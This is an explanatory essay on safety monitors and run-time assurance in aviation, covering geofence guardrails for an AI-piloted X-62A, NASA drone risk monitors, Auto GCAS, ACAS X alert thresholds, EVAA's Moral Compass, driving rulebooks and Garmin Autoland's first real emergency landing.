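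Singletary and colleagues answer that engineers routinely design aircraft controls with simplified models. They also cite research showing that this type of safety controller can give practical guarantees for complex machines using a much simpler model, and successful tests on drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots. This reasonably defends the method but doesn't show how large the simplified model's error is on this aircraft. Designers would have to measure that error in the wind, speeds and loads they expect, and add a margin to cover it.

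The guarantee also covers only the constraints written into h. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and Guardrails had no constraint to prevent it. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wings meet the air, as well as a way to avoid other aircraft. Each new constraint must work with the backup manoeuvre, since a level turn away from a geofence may take the aircraft into the path of another.

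The aircraft must also remain safe after the manoeuvre ends. In the tests, the geofence was a single straight line, so an aircraft that had turned round could fly away from it indefinitely, but inside a small enclosed area it would soon reach the opposite side. The aircraft will also run out of fuel eventually, so it needs a place to land even if the backup manoeuvre is, in theory, safe indefinitely.

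No AI pilot took part in the September 2024 tests. The proof applies equally to human and AI pilots, and a pilot who is trying to break the limits is a demanding test. Still, a neural network might send faster or stranger commands than a person would, and these could expose errors in the model of the controls. Finding out would require flights with such a network.

AI agents flew the X-62A again in April 2026, using live infrared data to carry out 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that a parallel programme tested "enhanced safety rules" intended to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that users set. Neither account explains how the rules worked or gives results for them.

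Finally, Guardrails does not guarantee that the aircraft will complete its mission. If the hospital lay beyond the closed airspace, the policy might keep steering towards it while Guardrails kept turning the aircraft along the boundary. This could continue until the aircraft ran low on fuel, without it ever breaching the geofence. To deliver the blood, the policy would have to detect that the direct route was closed and plan another. Sending the policy a signal whenever the backup takes over, and training it with the safety system running, would help.

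### NASA's risk monitors for city drones

A drone over a city has no pilot on board, and turning away is often not enough to make it safe. NASA has tested a monitor that can order a drone to hover, fly to an assigned landing point or land immediately. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, by Ancel, Young and colleagues, describes the monitor, which runs separately from the drone's commercial autopilot and is meant to be simpler and more thoroughly assured.

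The monitor compares sensor readings with fixed limits and recommends a response to each hazard. If several hazards occur at once, it chooses the response with the highest priority. The settings below are from later flight tests, which Ancel, Moore and colleagues describe in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*.

| Hazard | Response | Priority |
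|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation fails | Land immediately | 1 |
| Less than 200 seconds of battery left | Land immediately | 1 |
| Pilot's radio link lost | Fly to the assigned landing point | 2 |
| Obstacle less than 50 feet away | Hover | 3 |

The monitor also estimates the danger to people below by combining the probability that the drone will lose control with the probability that the resulting crash would seriously injure or kill someone. The second probability depends on where the drone would likely crash, how many people are there and whether a roof would protect them.

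In the design by Ancel and colleagues, a drone with a 10% to 50% chance of losing control would continue its flight if a crash had less than a 25% chance of causing a casualty. It would fly to a landing point if that chance was between 25% and 75%, and land immediately if it was 75% or higher. The monitor could therefore let a flight continue with an almost one in eight chance of hurting someone (50% times just under 25%). Operators can change the settings, and they would surely need much stricter ones over a real city.

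A separate unit called Safeguard keeps the drone inside its permitted area. It continuously predicts where the drone would hit the ground if it lost all power. If that point is outside the boundary, Safeguard raises an alarm, even if the drone is still inside. The limit therefore depends on the drone's speed and height as well as its position.

Ancel and colleagues first tested the risk software on the ground with 92 combinations of sensor conditions, chosen to exercise every part of its decision model. The first round exposed a design error, which they corrected before repeating all the cases. The error shows that even a simple monitor needs such thorough testing, which would be impossible for a large neural network.

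NASA flew over an empty test range and added virtual buildings and crowds. In 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the monitor only recorded the commands it would have sent. In another 54 flights, up to October 2023, it could take control. The monitor responded at least once a second, and the autopilot almost always carried out its commands nearly at once.

One of these flights exposed a difficulty with a fixed priority order. The drone was between two virtual buildings and above a dense virtual crowd, in a simulated high wind that made a loss of control more likely. The monitor had two recommendations, to hover because of the buildings and to land because of the crowd. It chose to land, as its designers intended, and the drone was descending when the pilot took over. Landing immediately reduces the time in which the drone could fall out of control, but here it would have brought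 spinning propellers down among the people the rule was meant to protect. Flying on for a few seconds might have been safer, but the monitor's list of responses did not include comparing the two options.

The flights tested whether the monitor chose the intended response and whether the autopilot accepted it, but not what happened afterwards, because the pilot took over after each intervention. Ancel and colleagues say that the virtual city was good for verifying that the system does what its designers specified, but did not fully validate the system for real use.

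The system also lacked one of ASTM's five parts, an independent, highly assured controller that could replace the autopilot. Every landing or hover relied on the same commercial autopilot that the monitor was supervising. If the autopilot had lost control of the drone, the monitor could have detected the failure and ordered a landing, but nothing on board could have carried it out.

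## When should a safety system hold back?

A safety system's intervention can itself be dangerous. NASA's monitor, for example, ordered a drone to land in a virtual crowd. Designers have to decide how sure a system must be of a threat before it acts. Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, waits longer than most people expect, because preventing collisions ranks last among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering.

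### Why preventing collisions comes last

Auto GCAS is a run-time assurance system for a human pilot. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Hobbs and Li point out that it contains no machine learning.

"Do no harm" means the system does nothing unless it is sure of helping. The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* gives the example of faulty attitude sensors. If the software can't verify which way up the aircraft is, it inhibits itself, because a pull-up from the wrong attitude could fly the aircraft into the ground.

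"Do not interfere" ranks above preventing collisions because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, and it can't protect anyone while it is off. In one study that Hobbs and Li cite, a pilot thought a single mistake by the system would probably be enough to make pilots switch it off. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (2011), the system's developers, Whitcomb and colleagues, also rank preventing nuisances above recovering the aircraft. To learn what pilots would consider a nuisance, they used a version of the recovery that pilots trigger themselves.

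Auto GCAS therefore acts only after the point at which a pilot would normally have pulled up, so a pilot who is flying low on purpose should never notice it. It waits just as long when the pilot has lost consciousness, but a fighter can climb sharply enough that it usually still avoids the ground.

The ranking works more like the safety threshold that Skalse and Abate describe than a strict priority order. The designers first make harm and interference rare enough, then prevent as many collisions as they can. Under a strict order, a system that was always off would rank first because it would never interfere.

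Hobbs and Li reported in 2023 that Auto GCAS had saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives the same figures. AFRL had counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved up to July 2020. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one of the rescued pilots, a trainee who blacked out under high g and could not have responded to any warning.

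Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, so the crash record is firmer evidence. According to AFRL, ground collisions accounted for about half of all F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths. Whitcomb and colleagues had aimed to cut such crashes by 75%. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy Architecture* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) reports that no aircraft with the system installed has had a ground collision.

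### Bringing the system to small aircraft

Hook and colleagues cite an estimate that a similar system could prevent up to 26% of fatal accidents in US general aviation, which is mostly private and training flights. That would save about 110 lives a year. But a light aircraft climbs poorly and its autopilot generally commands less than 2 g, so the system has to start a recovery earlier than on a fighter, when it is less clear that the pilot needs one.

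A safety system can hold back longer if it has more than one escape maneuver available. The F-16's system has only one, straight ahead. The NASA software that Hook and colleagues tested for light aircraft continuously predicts three: a climbing left turn, a straight climb and a climbing right turn. It takes over only when the last of the three is about to become impossible. This gives the pilot as much time as possible, but if the prediction for the last maneuver is wrong, no other remains.

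The FAA sponsored a study of how such a system could gain approval, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024). The study distinguishes two kinds of unwanted activation. In a nuisance activation, the system works as designed but acts unnecessarily or too early, and the pilot could ignore it without danger. An erroneous activation has no obvious reason or results from a fault, such as an error in the terrain map, and it can create a risk of collision where there was none. The study proposes a limit for each of the three priorities.

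| Priority | Unwanted event | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Do no harm | Erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision | 1 in 10,000 flight hours near airports, 1 in 100,000 en route |
| Do not interfere | Nuisance activation | 1 in 1,000 flight hours en route, at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain; 1 in 10 for continuous flight at 500 feet |
| Prevent collisions | Recovery that fails to clear the terrain | 1 in 1,000 |

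The strictest limit applies to harm, as the ranking suggests. LeClair and colleagues sometimes state the last limit per flight hour and sometimes compare it with a pilot's chance of crashing from the moment the system activates. Only the second reading makes sense as a limit on crashes, because their baseline for general aviation is about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours. Even a system that never saved anyone would easily meet a limit of one failed recovery per 1,000 flight hours.

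They also use a risk ratio, which compares collisions with and without the system:

risk ratio = (collisions it can't prevent + failed recoveries + collisions it causes) ÷ collisions without it

Suppose a fleet would have 100 collisions without the system. With it, 30 still happen in situations it doesn't cover, 5 happen because a recovery fails, and the system causes 2 new ones. The ratio of collisions with the system to collisions without it is 0.37, so the fleet is much safer. But a good ratio is not enough, because the people in the 2 new collisions would have been safe without the system, and the ratio offsets their loss against the collisions prevented for others. LeClair and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where a safety system contributed to accidents, and conclude that designers must also minimise the risk of causing collisions in safe flight.

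### How early is too early?

Light aircraft can already carry a terrain warning system, but pilots often ignore it or switch it off. LeClair and colleagues attribute this to the system's standard, which sets margins mainly in feet. They converted these margins into the time a pilot would have left to start a pull-up and still clear the ground.

| Descent rate in cruise, feet per minute | Latest permitted warning | Earliest permitted warning |
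|---|---|---|
| 250 | 51 seconds left | 137 seconds left |
| 500 | 27 seconds left | 77 seconds left |
| 2,000 | 9 seconds left | 32 seconds left |
| 4,000 | 6 seconds left | 24 seconds left |

An aircraft descending at 250 feet per minute takes 48 seconds to pass through the required 200-foot margin, and the standard adds three seconds for the pilot to react. So in a gentle descent, the system must warn the pilot almost a minute before any action is necessary. For an automatic takeover, LeClair and colleagues consider 4 to 10 seconds acceptable if the pilot is unaware and disoriented.

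The proposals are based on 53 test flights with an experimental system, totaling 61 hours. The system's nuisance rate was described as low, but the test pilots called some activations nuisances even though every activation passed the warning standard's nuisance test. A designer could therefore meet that standard and still build a system that pilots would switch off. The 61 hours were also far too few to confirm a rate of one nuisance in 1,000 hours.

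Hook and colleagues tested a different version of the NASA software on far more flight data. They took position records from Cessna 172 flights near Los Angeles, reconstructed the aircraft's movements, and checked when the software would have taken over. In 8,241 flight segments totaling 3,377 hours, it would have taken over 6,757 times, or about twice an hour. It would have done so at least once in 34% of the segments.

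Some of these activations were reasonable, such as those during practice emergency landings away from a runway, and a few came from faulty altitude records. Most happened close to runways, where pilots fly low on purpose. The software already suppressed activations inside a rectangle around each known runway, which cut them from 3,482 to 1,819 in one month of data. Many of the remaining activations happened just outside the rectangles, as pilots lined up to land. Hook and colleagues suggest suppressing activations within a set distance of the runway instead, but a larger zone would also leave more low flying unprotected.

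They then tested protection in 64,493 simulated flights, many of them over mountains. An autopilot flew the aircraft towards the ground until the software intervened. The software intervened 49,804 times and prevented a crash in 98.45% of those cases. The failure rate of 1.55% is about 15 times LeClair and colleagues' limit, but the scenarios were deliberately harsh. Many failures happened near stalling speed in steep terrain.

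Most recoveries cleared the ground by more than the 50-foot buffer, which suggests that the software often acted earlier than it had to. Hook and colleagues conclude that it tends towards high protection but also many nuisance interruptions, and that designers may have to give up some protection to reduce them.

Some of the problem comes from inaccurate predictions. The software predicted left-turn recoveries less accurately than others, and 3.4% of left-turn recoveries failed, compared with 1.2% of right-turn ones. Better predictions could prevent some of these crashes and let the software wait longer before intervening. Designers need to choose between more protection and fewer unnecessary interventions only once they have run out of such improvements.

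### ACAS X puts a price on an alert

The designers of Auto GCAS used rules and flight tests to decide when the system should intervene. For ACAS X, which helps aircraft avoid midair collisions, designers assign penalties to collisions and alerts, and a computer uses them to calculate when the system should alert.

Its predecessor, TCAS, is required on large airliners and tells crews to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. According to LeClair and colleagues, these instructions come 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach and assume that the pilot responds within five seconds. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) explain in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* that TCAS has substantially reduced the risk of collision, but that engineers find its logic hard to modify.

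Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed the alternative for the FAA, in reports that include *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) and *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (2011). In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain that the problem is difficult because the sensors are noisy and pilots and aircraft vary in how they respond.

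The approach treats an encounter as a Markov decision process. In a simplified version, the state consists of the altitude difference between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the seconds until they pass each other, and the instruction on the pilot's display. Each second, the software can display no instruction or an instruction to climb or descend. The next state is random because the pilot may respond slowly and the other aircraft may turn.

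The designers assign a large cost to a near mid-air collision, which researchers usually define as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They assign a small cost to an alert. The best action in each state is the one with the lowest expected total:

J(s) = the minimum over actions a of [cost of a in s + average of J(next state)]

J(s) is the expected cost from state s onwards if every later choice is the best one. The computer calculates J by dynamic programming. It starts at the moment the aircraft pass, when J is the cost of a near collision if one occurs and zero otherwise, and works backwards one second at a time.

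The computer does all this before the aircraft flies and stores the results in a table. With 40 altitude differences, 20 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 40 time steps and 5 possible displays, the simplified table would have 3.2 million states. In flight, the software only looks up the costs of the available actions and selects the action with the lowest cost. If the sensor readings fit several states, it can average each action's costs across those states, weighted by how likely each state is.

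Unlike the mission planners, which are trained by trial and error, this method starts from a model of how aircraft and pilots behave. The designers supply the model, and the computer calculates the best policy for it. Engineers can then train an approximation of that policy. Hobbs and Li mention a neural network trained as a compressed substitute for the table in ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft.

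### When is an alert worth its cost?

If the software has only one chance to alert, the threshold comes from comparing the expected loss with and without an alert. Let p₀ be the probability of a collision without an alert and p₁ the probability with one. Let K be the loss from a collision and k the loss from an alert.

expected cost of silence = p₀ × K

expected cost of an alert = p₁ × K + k

The alert is cheaper when:

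(p₀ − p₁) × K > k, or p₀ − p₁ > k ÷ K

The software should alert when the manoeuvre's reduction in collision probability, multiplied by the penalty for a collision, exceeds the penalty for an alert. If the penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 1 for an alert, it should alert when the manoeuvre reduces the collision probability by more than 1 in 10,000. These penalties are illustrative, not those used in ACAS X.

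Suppose the risk is 3 in 10,000 and a climb would reduce it to 1 in 10,000. The alert reduces the expected penalty by 2 and adds a penalty of 1, so it is worthwhile. If the climb would only reduce the risk to 2.5 in 10,000, the alert reduces the expected penalty by 0.5, and the software should not issue it, even though the initial risk is the same. The formula also rules out any alert that would increase the risk, however small the alert penalty, provided that the model predicts the effect of the manoeuvre correctly.

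The ratio also shows how many unnecessary alerts the designers will accept. At the threshold, pilots would receive 10,000 alerts for each collision prevented.

In a real encounter, the software can also wait and look again. Suppose the risk is now 5 in 10,000, and an immediate alert would remove all of it at a cost of 1. Silence throughout would cost 5, so the simple threshold favours an alert. But in five seconds, better measurements will show a 99% chance that the aircraft are passing safely and a 1% chance that the risk is really 5%. A late alert would remove only 90% of that risk, leaving 0.5%:

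expected cost of waiting = 0.01 × (1 + 0.005 × 10,000) = 0.51

Waiting has a lower expected penalty than alerting now, because it usually avoids the alert altogether. If the late manoeuvre removed only half the risk, the expected penalty for waiting would be 2.51 and the software should alert immediately. In this example, waiting is better as long as a late manoeuvre still removes at least about 80% of the risk. The same reasoning explains why a system on a fighter that can pull 5 g can wait longer than one on a Cessna. The full ACAS X calculation includes the option to wait, since each entry in the table accounts for what the software could still do later.

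### Who sets the price?

Designers can treat the penalties as adjustable settings rather than as estimates of what a life or an interruption is worth. They choose a set of penalties, compute the table, simulate many encounters, and count the near collisions and alerts. If pilots or controllers object to a particular kind of alert, such as an instruction to climb followed by one to descend, the designers can raise its penalty and compute a new table.

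Holland and colleagues wanted the system's performance to be suitable and acceptable as well as safe, so minimising collisions was only one of their goals. Asking users makes sense because they know which alerts disrupt normal flying. It also gives the people annoyed by alerts a say in how much collision risk remains, but passengers, who share that risk, do not tune the table.

*ACAS X*, from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, reports billions of simulated flight hours, dramatically fewer nuisance alerts and better safety, but gives no rates for nuisance alerts or safety. Both can improve at once if the old logic was alerting at the wrong times, because a better model of the encounter removes useless alerts and adds useful ones. Once the logic is the best possible for its model, changing the penalties it uses can only improve one by worsening the other.

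### Should convenience ever count against a collision?

Designers have good reason to put collisions and alerts in the same sum, though a critic could object that a collision kills people and an alert merely annoys them. If alerts carry no weight, k is zero, so the threshold is also zero and the software must alert whenever a manoeuvre would reduce the risk at all. Pilots would spend much of a busy flight climbing and descending to avoid aircraft that were never going to hit them. Strict priority grounds the blood aircraft for the same reason.

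Unnecessary alerts also kill people. LeClair and colleagues attribute some of the ground collisions that still occur to warning systems that pilots ignore or disable. In a hypothetical example, two systems each face 100 encounters that would otherwise end in a collision. The first alerts in 99 of them, but pilots have heard so many false alarms that they follow only 70% of its instructions, so it prevents about 69 collisions. The second alerts in 95, and pilots follow 95% of its instructions, so it prevents about 90.

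The designers' model has to include this behaviour for the table to reflect it. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, note that earlier work optimised the logic for a pilot who responds to every alert in the same predictable way, and that safety can suffer when real pilots don't. They extended the method to pilots whose response is uncertain. If a pilot follows an alert with probability q and otherwise carries on as before, the condition becomes:

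q × (p₀ − p₁) > k ÷ K

On its own, this makes the software alert less often when pilots are less likely to respond. It doesn't account for how a false alarm today makes the pilot less likely to respond next year. Designers can represent that loss of trust only roughly, through the penalty they assign to each alert.

A critic who cares only about collisions should still accept counting 10,000 alerts as equal to one collision if every 10,000 alerts cause about one later collision, through lost trust or through the manoeuvres themselves. If a million alerts cause only one, safety justifies 1% of the weight given to each alert, and the other 99% is for convenience. Evidence that pilots ignore and disable systems prone to nuisance alerts shows that these alerts reduce safety, but not by how much. The objection therefore doesn't rule out giving alerts some weight, but it is a good reason to make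 designers state how much of that weight rests on safety.

The answer may also change when there is no pilot. False alarms don't make a trained policy start ignoring alerts, and it can't switch off a monitor that its designers have kept out of its control. The operator of the blood aircraft could still switch the monitor off if too many deliveries arrived late, and every avoidance manoeuvre would still use fuel and might bring the aircraft closer to something else. But these drawbacks are different from an airline crew's loss of trust, and probably smaller for a brief turn in open sky. If a designer reused the alert penalty set for a crew, the system would hold back partly for a reason that no longer applied.

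## Who ranks the constraints when they conflict?

An aircraft can reach a point where it can't keep all of its safety constraints, even if it gives up the mission. Suppose the blood aircraft is flying along the edge of the closed airspace, with the boundary 100 metres to its right, when a light aircraft comes straight towards it. Under a rule of the air quoted in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023), two aircraft that approach head-on must each turn right. For the blood aircraft, that means entering the closed airspace, where the helicopters are working. If it turns left and the other pilot follows the rule, the two aircraft turn into each other. Unless it can climb or descend in time, no action meets both constraints:

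(actions that avoid the aircraft) ∩ (actions that stay out of the closed airspace) = ∅

A forced landing can create the same problem. *Risk Assessment for Autonomous Landing in Urban Environments using Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes a rule requiring one class of small drone to keep a horizontal distance from any uninvolved person that is at least equal to its height, and never less than 30 metres. If the motor stops over a crowded town centre, the drone will come down, and there may be nowhere to land that meets the rule.

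A list of constraints settles neither case. Somebody has to decide in advance which constraint the aircraft should break, and how badly.

### NASA's Moral Compass

The NASA monitor that ordered a drone to land in a virtual crowd used a fixed list of responses. Another NASA design, the Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), determines in flight which hazard matters most. NASA developed it with the FAA and the US Department of Defense, mainly for uncrewed aircraft. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, EVAA ranks human safety above property and property above the mission. In some circumstances it may let the drone be damaged or destroyed to avoid a crewed aircraft.

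EVAA is a run-time assurance system with several monitors. Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* shows separate monitors for terrain, other aircraft, geofences and forced landings, among others. Mark Skoog, who led the project, explained in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021) that one monitor covering every hazard would become as hard to certify as an AI system.

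Each monitor estimates the consequence of not getting control of the aircraft, using weights from a separate set of "rules of behavior". A central function called the Moral Compass then gives control to the monitor with the highest consequence. These invented numbers show how it might handle the head-on encounter:

| Task | Result if it doesn't get control | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid other aircraft | Collision that could kill the other pilot | 100 |
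| Stay out of closed airspace | Possible danger to helicopter crews | 60 |
| Avoid terrain | None at this height | 0 |
| Deliver the blood | Late arrival | 10 |

The traffic monitor gets control and turns the aircraft right, into the closed airspace. Once the other aircraft has passed, the traffic monitor's number falls to zero, so the geofence monitor takes over and steers the aircraft out.

The same method can sacrifice the drone. If the drone could avoid the light aircraft only by diving into an empty field, the terrain monitor might report 30 for the loss of an uncrewed aircraft, and the traffic monitor's 100 would still take priority. If there were a house in the field, the terrain monitor would have to report a much higher number, so the ranking depends on whether that monitor can detect the house.

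Unlike the scores used to train a policy, the Moral Compass compares consequences instead of adding them up. This prevents many small harms from outweighing a large one. Noise, delay and a geofence violation could total 120 points without overriding a collision worth 100. But the losing monitors then have no effect on how the winning monitor flies the aircraft. For example, a climb and a right turn might both avoid the other aircraft, while only the climb also keeps the blood aircraft out of the closed airspace. A traffic monitor that considers only traffic might choose either.

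Designers also have to decide whether to weight consequences by probability. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a collision, and entry into the closed airspace is certain. On severity alone, the traffic monitor takes priority with a score of 100 to the geofence monitor's 60. Multiplying severity by probability reduces the traffic monitor's score to 1, so the geofence monitor takes priority. In Skoog's account, each monitor watches for an imminent breach, so most of the probabilities would already be high when monitors conflict. A later NASA article describes the Moral Compass as "weighing the odds of safety", which suggests that probability plays some part.

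### How far EVAA got

NASA planned to build EVAA in four stages. In the first, EVAA would only receive sensor data. In the second, a person could throw a switch to make it fly an avoidance manoeuvre, which would let engineers measure how much room each manoeuvre needs. The third would add automatic avoidance of terrain and aircraft, and the fourth would add forced landings, geofences and route changes. The test aircraft was to be the HQ-90, a 120-pound drone that takes off vertically and flies on wings.

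The pandemic kept the team from completing the flight tests, according to NASA. The team did fly a smaller drone in March 2021 to collect navigation data, according to a NASA photo caption. In simulators, EVAA avoided midair collisions at a far better rate than the standards then under consideration for small drones would have required. In rural and wilderness areas, its forced landing system did at least as well as a human pilot choosing a site by eye.

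These results are for individual monitors, so they are weak evidence that the Moral Compass chooses well between them. The landing results also come from places with few people below, where a forced landing is least likely to conflict with anyone's safety.

NASA has since made the software available through its technology transfer office. The ground collision software that Hook and colleagues tested on Cessna flight records belongs to EVAA, so at least that part has lasted longer. *Design and Evaluation of Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture's (EVAA) Intent Manager Interface* (2022), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes a display meant to help people understand EVAA's intended actions.

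### Rulebooks

Engineers working on self-driving cars have a more formal way to rank constraints. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, define a rule as a function that measures how badly an outcome breaks a requirement, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between some or all of them. It doesn't rule out any outcome, because a vehicle with only terrible options must still take the least terrible one.

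Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if the following holds:

for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, x does better than y on some higher-priority rule

Suppose the storm has moved in behind the aircraft carrying blood, so it can't turn back. It can take the detour or fly through the closed airspace for four minutes, a figure invented for this example.

| Rule | Detour | Closed airspace |
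|---|---|---|
| Minutes in closed airspace | 0 | 4 |
| Minutes short of the fuel reserve | 7 | 0 |
| Minutes late | 7 | 0 |

The detour is better if the airspace rule ranks above the fuel rule, and crossing is better if the fuel rule ranks higher. The designers may also leave the two rules unranked, which makes the ranking a partial order. In that case, neither option is better. Crossing delivers the blood on time, but that doesn't make it the better option because punctuality ranks below both rules.

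A partial order lets a regulator set a few priorities and shows which ones remain undecided. But an aircraft still has to act when undecided constraints conflict. In their work on self-driving cars, Censi and colleagues have developers add priorities until every conflict is resolved. About 15 rules were enough for their production software. They estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

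How the designers measure a violation matters as much as its rank. If a rule scores 1 for any entry into closed airspace, an aircraft already inside has no reason to leave. Counting the minutes spent inside gives it one. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, give a similar example from driving. If a rule about keeping clear of other cars scores only the worst moment of a trip, a car that is often slightly too close does better than one that comes very close once. If the rule adds up all the violations, that order may reverse.

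Chang and colleagues also turn a ranking into a single number by giving each rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it. With four rules in strict order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Breaking the top rule adds a penalty of 8, which is more than the 7 for breaking all the others. This works because each rule is either broken or kept. If violations came in degrees, a large enough violation of a low rule could outweigh a small violation of the top one.

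### Adding an acceptable risk to each rule

A rulebook in strict order has the weakness of any strict priority. If the airspace rule ranks first, the aircraft will use up most of its fuel reserve to avoid clipping the boundary for one second. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, deals with this by giving each rule a way to measure risk and a threshold:

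excess risk = max(risk − threshold, 0)

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) extends the safety threshold that Skalse and Abate describe to any number of ranked rules. Options that meet a rule's threshold tie on that rule and are compared on the next rule down. The paper also presents an algorithm that searches for the best policy under such a rulebook and calculates how far the policy it finds could be from the best one.

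Wongpiromsarn's main example is a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement. There is a 0.1% chance that somebody steps into the road whatever the car does. Slowing gently raises this to 1%, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross, though any collision would then happen at about 13 metres per second. The car can also brake hard and stop in time, or keep its speed and move one metre out of its lane. Avoiding collisions ranks first, then staying in the lane, then traffic flow and comfort.

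| Acceptable collision risk | Leaving the lane by 1 metre | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of up to 0.1% | Not acceptable | Keep going |
| Probability below 0.1% | Not acceptable | Brake hard |
| Probability below 0.1% | Acceptable | Move over |
| Any probability, if the impact is no faster than about 13 metres per second | Not acceptable | Slow gently |

The rules are in the same order in every row, yet each of the four options comes out best once. A regulator that approved only the order would therefore have approved very little about how the car drives. The last row uses a reasonable-sounding measure that limits the speed of the worst possible impact but ignores its probability, so it selects an option that makes a collision ten times as likely.

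Chang and colleagues found that their rankings aligned well with a public dataset of people's preferences between driving trajectories. Similar data could help rank an aircraft's lower priorities, such as noise against delay, but would be less helpful for the highest ones. Wongpiromsarn cites research in which people disagreed about the best way to drive, and few people have experience choosing where a drone should crash.

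### Avoiding the choice

In an article in FLYING magazine, computer scientist Michael Fisher describes a damaged aircraft that must land in a car park next to a school, a field full of animals or an empty road. If its fixed priorities were people, then animals, then property, it would choose the road. According to the article, a school bus might then appear.

Luuk van Dijk, who heads Daedalean, is sceptical of such dilemmas and thinks nobody should build a system that has to choose whom to kill each time it lands. Van Dijk thinks the system should have a plan ready before anything goes wrong. This is good advice for the blood aircraft. If it glides ten metres forward for every metre it descends, then from a height of 300 metres in still air it can reach a field three kilometres away. The route planner could keep it within that distance of an empty field for the whole flight.

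Planning like this makes the dilemma rarer, but it doesn't remove the need for a ranking. A route that stays near open fields may be longer and use more fuel, so the designers still have to decide how much delay the extra safety is worth. The field may also be full of people when the aircraft gets there.

### How Garmin Autoland chooses an airport

Garmin Autoland, a certified system, already makes some of these choices in aircraft with people on board. It takes over when a pilot can't fly, picks an airport and lands there. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding.

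Garmin's Autoland software weights factors including fuel, runway length, weather, terrain and airspace type, then ranks the available airports. According to Twin & Turbine's *Garmin Autoland*, this takes 0.8 seconds or less. Garmin's test pilots checked the results, and the engineers were satisfied when the pilots said they would have made the same choice.

The aircraft's manufacturer sets the weights. For the M600, a single-engine turboprop, Piper asked for a runway of at least 5,000 feet but accepted 4,500 if there was no other choice. Some limits also change during the flight. If the aircraft is already in rain heavier than its normal limit, the software relaxes the limit enough to continue, while still steering around heavy rain ahead. Without this exception, an aircraft in a storm would have no acceptable route out. Patent text on uspto.report describes a similar exception for airports.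 The device gives each destination a positive or negative "merit" and picks one with negative merit only when it finds none with positive merit.

The limits that Autoland leaves out also amount to a ranking. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, written when three aircraft models had the system, it avoids prohibited areas, known terrain and significant weather. It does not avoid restricted areas or temporary flight restrictions, check for closed runways, look out for other traffic or follow controllers' instructions. Authorities often close the airspace around a fire with a temporary flight restriction, so an aircraft under Autoland could fly through the kind of closed airspace that the blood aircraft has to avoid.

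Autoland in effect ranks a quick landing above some airspace limits. This ranking is easier to defend for Autoland than for the blood aircraft, because Autoland is for emergencies with people on board, when a pilot could also break those limits. It broadcasts a mayday call and waits 25 seconds before turning towards the airport, so that controllers can move other aircraft out of the way. The FAA notice warns other pilots what to expect. Autoland therefore relies on people outside the aircraft to reduce the danger it creates. If the blood aircraft used the same ranking for a late delivery, it would impose the same burden on those people even though there was no emergency in flight.

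### Autoland's first emergency

Autoland first landed an aircraft in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the aircraft there safely.

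Neither pilot was incapacitated, although the aircraft kept announcing "pilot incapacitation" by radio. The operator said the pilots left Autoland on because of the cloud, ice, mountains and unexplained loss of pressure, and cited their emergency authority under section 91.3. The pilots could switch the system off, but the operator described it as all-or-nothing, which suggests that they couldn't keep using it while changing one of its priorities.

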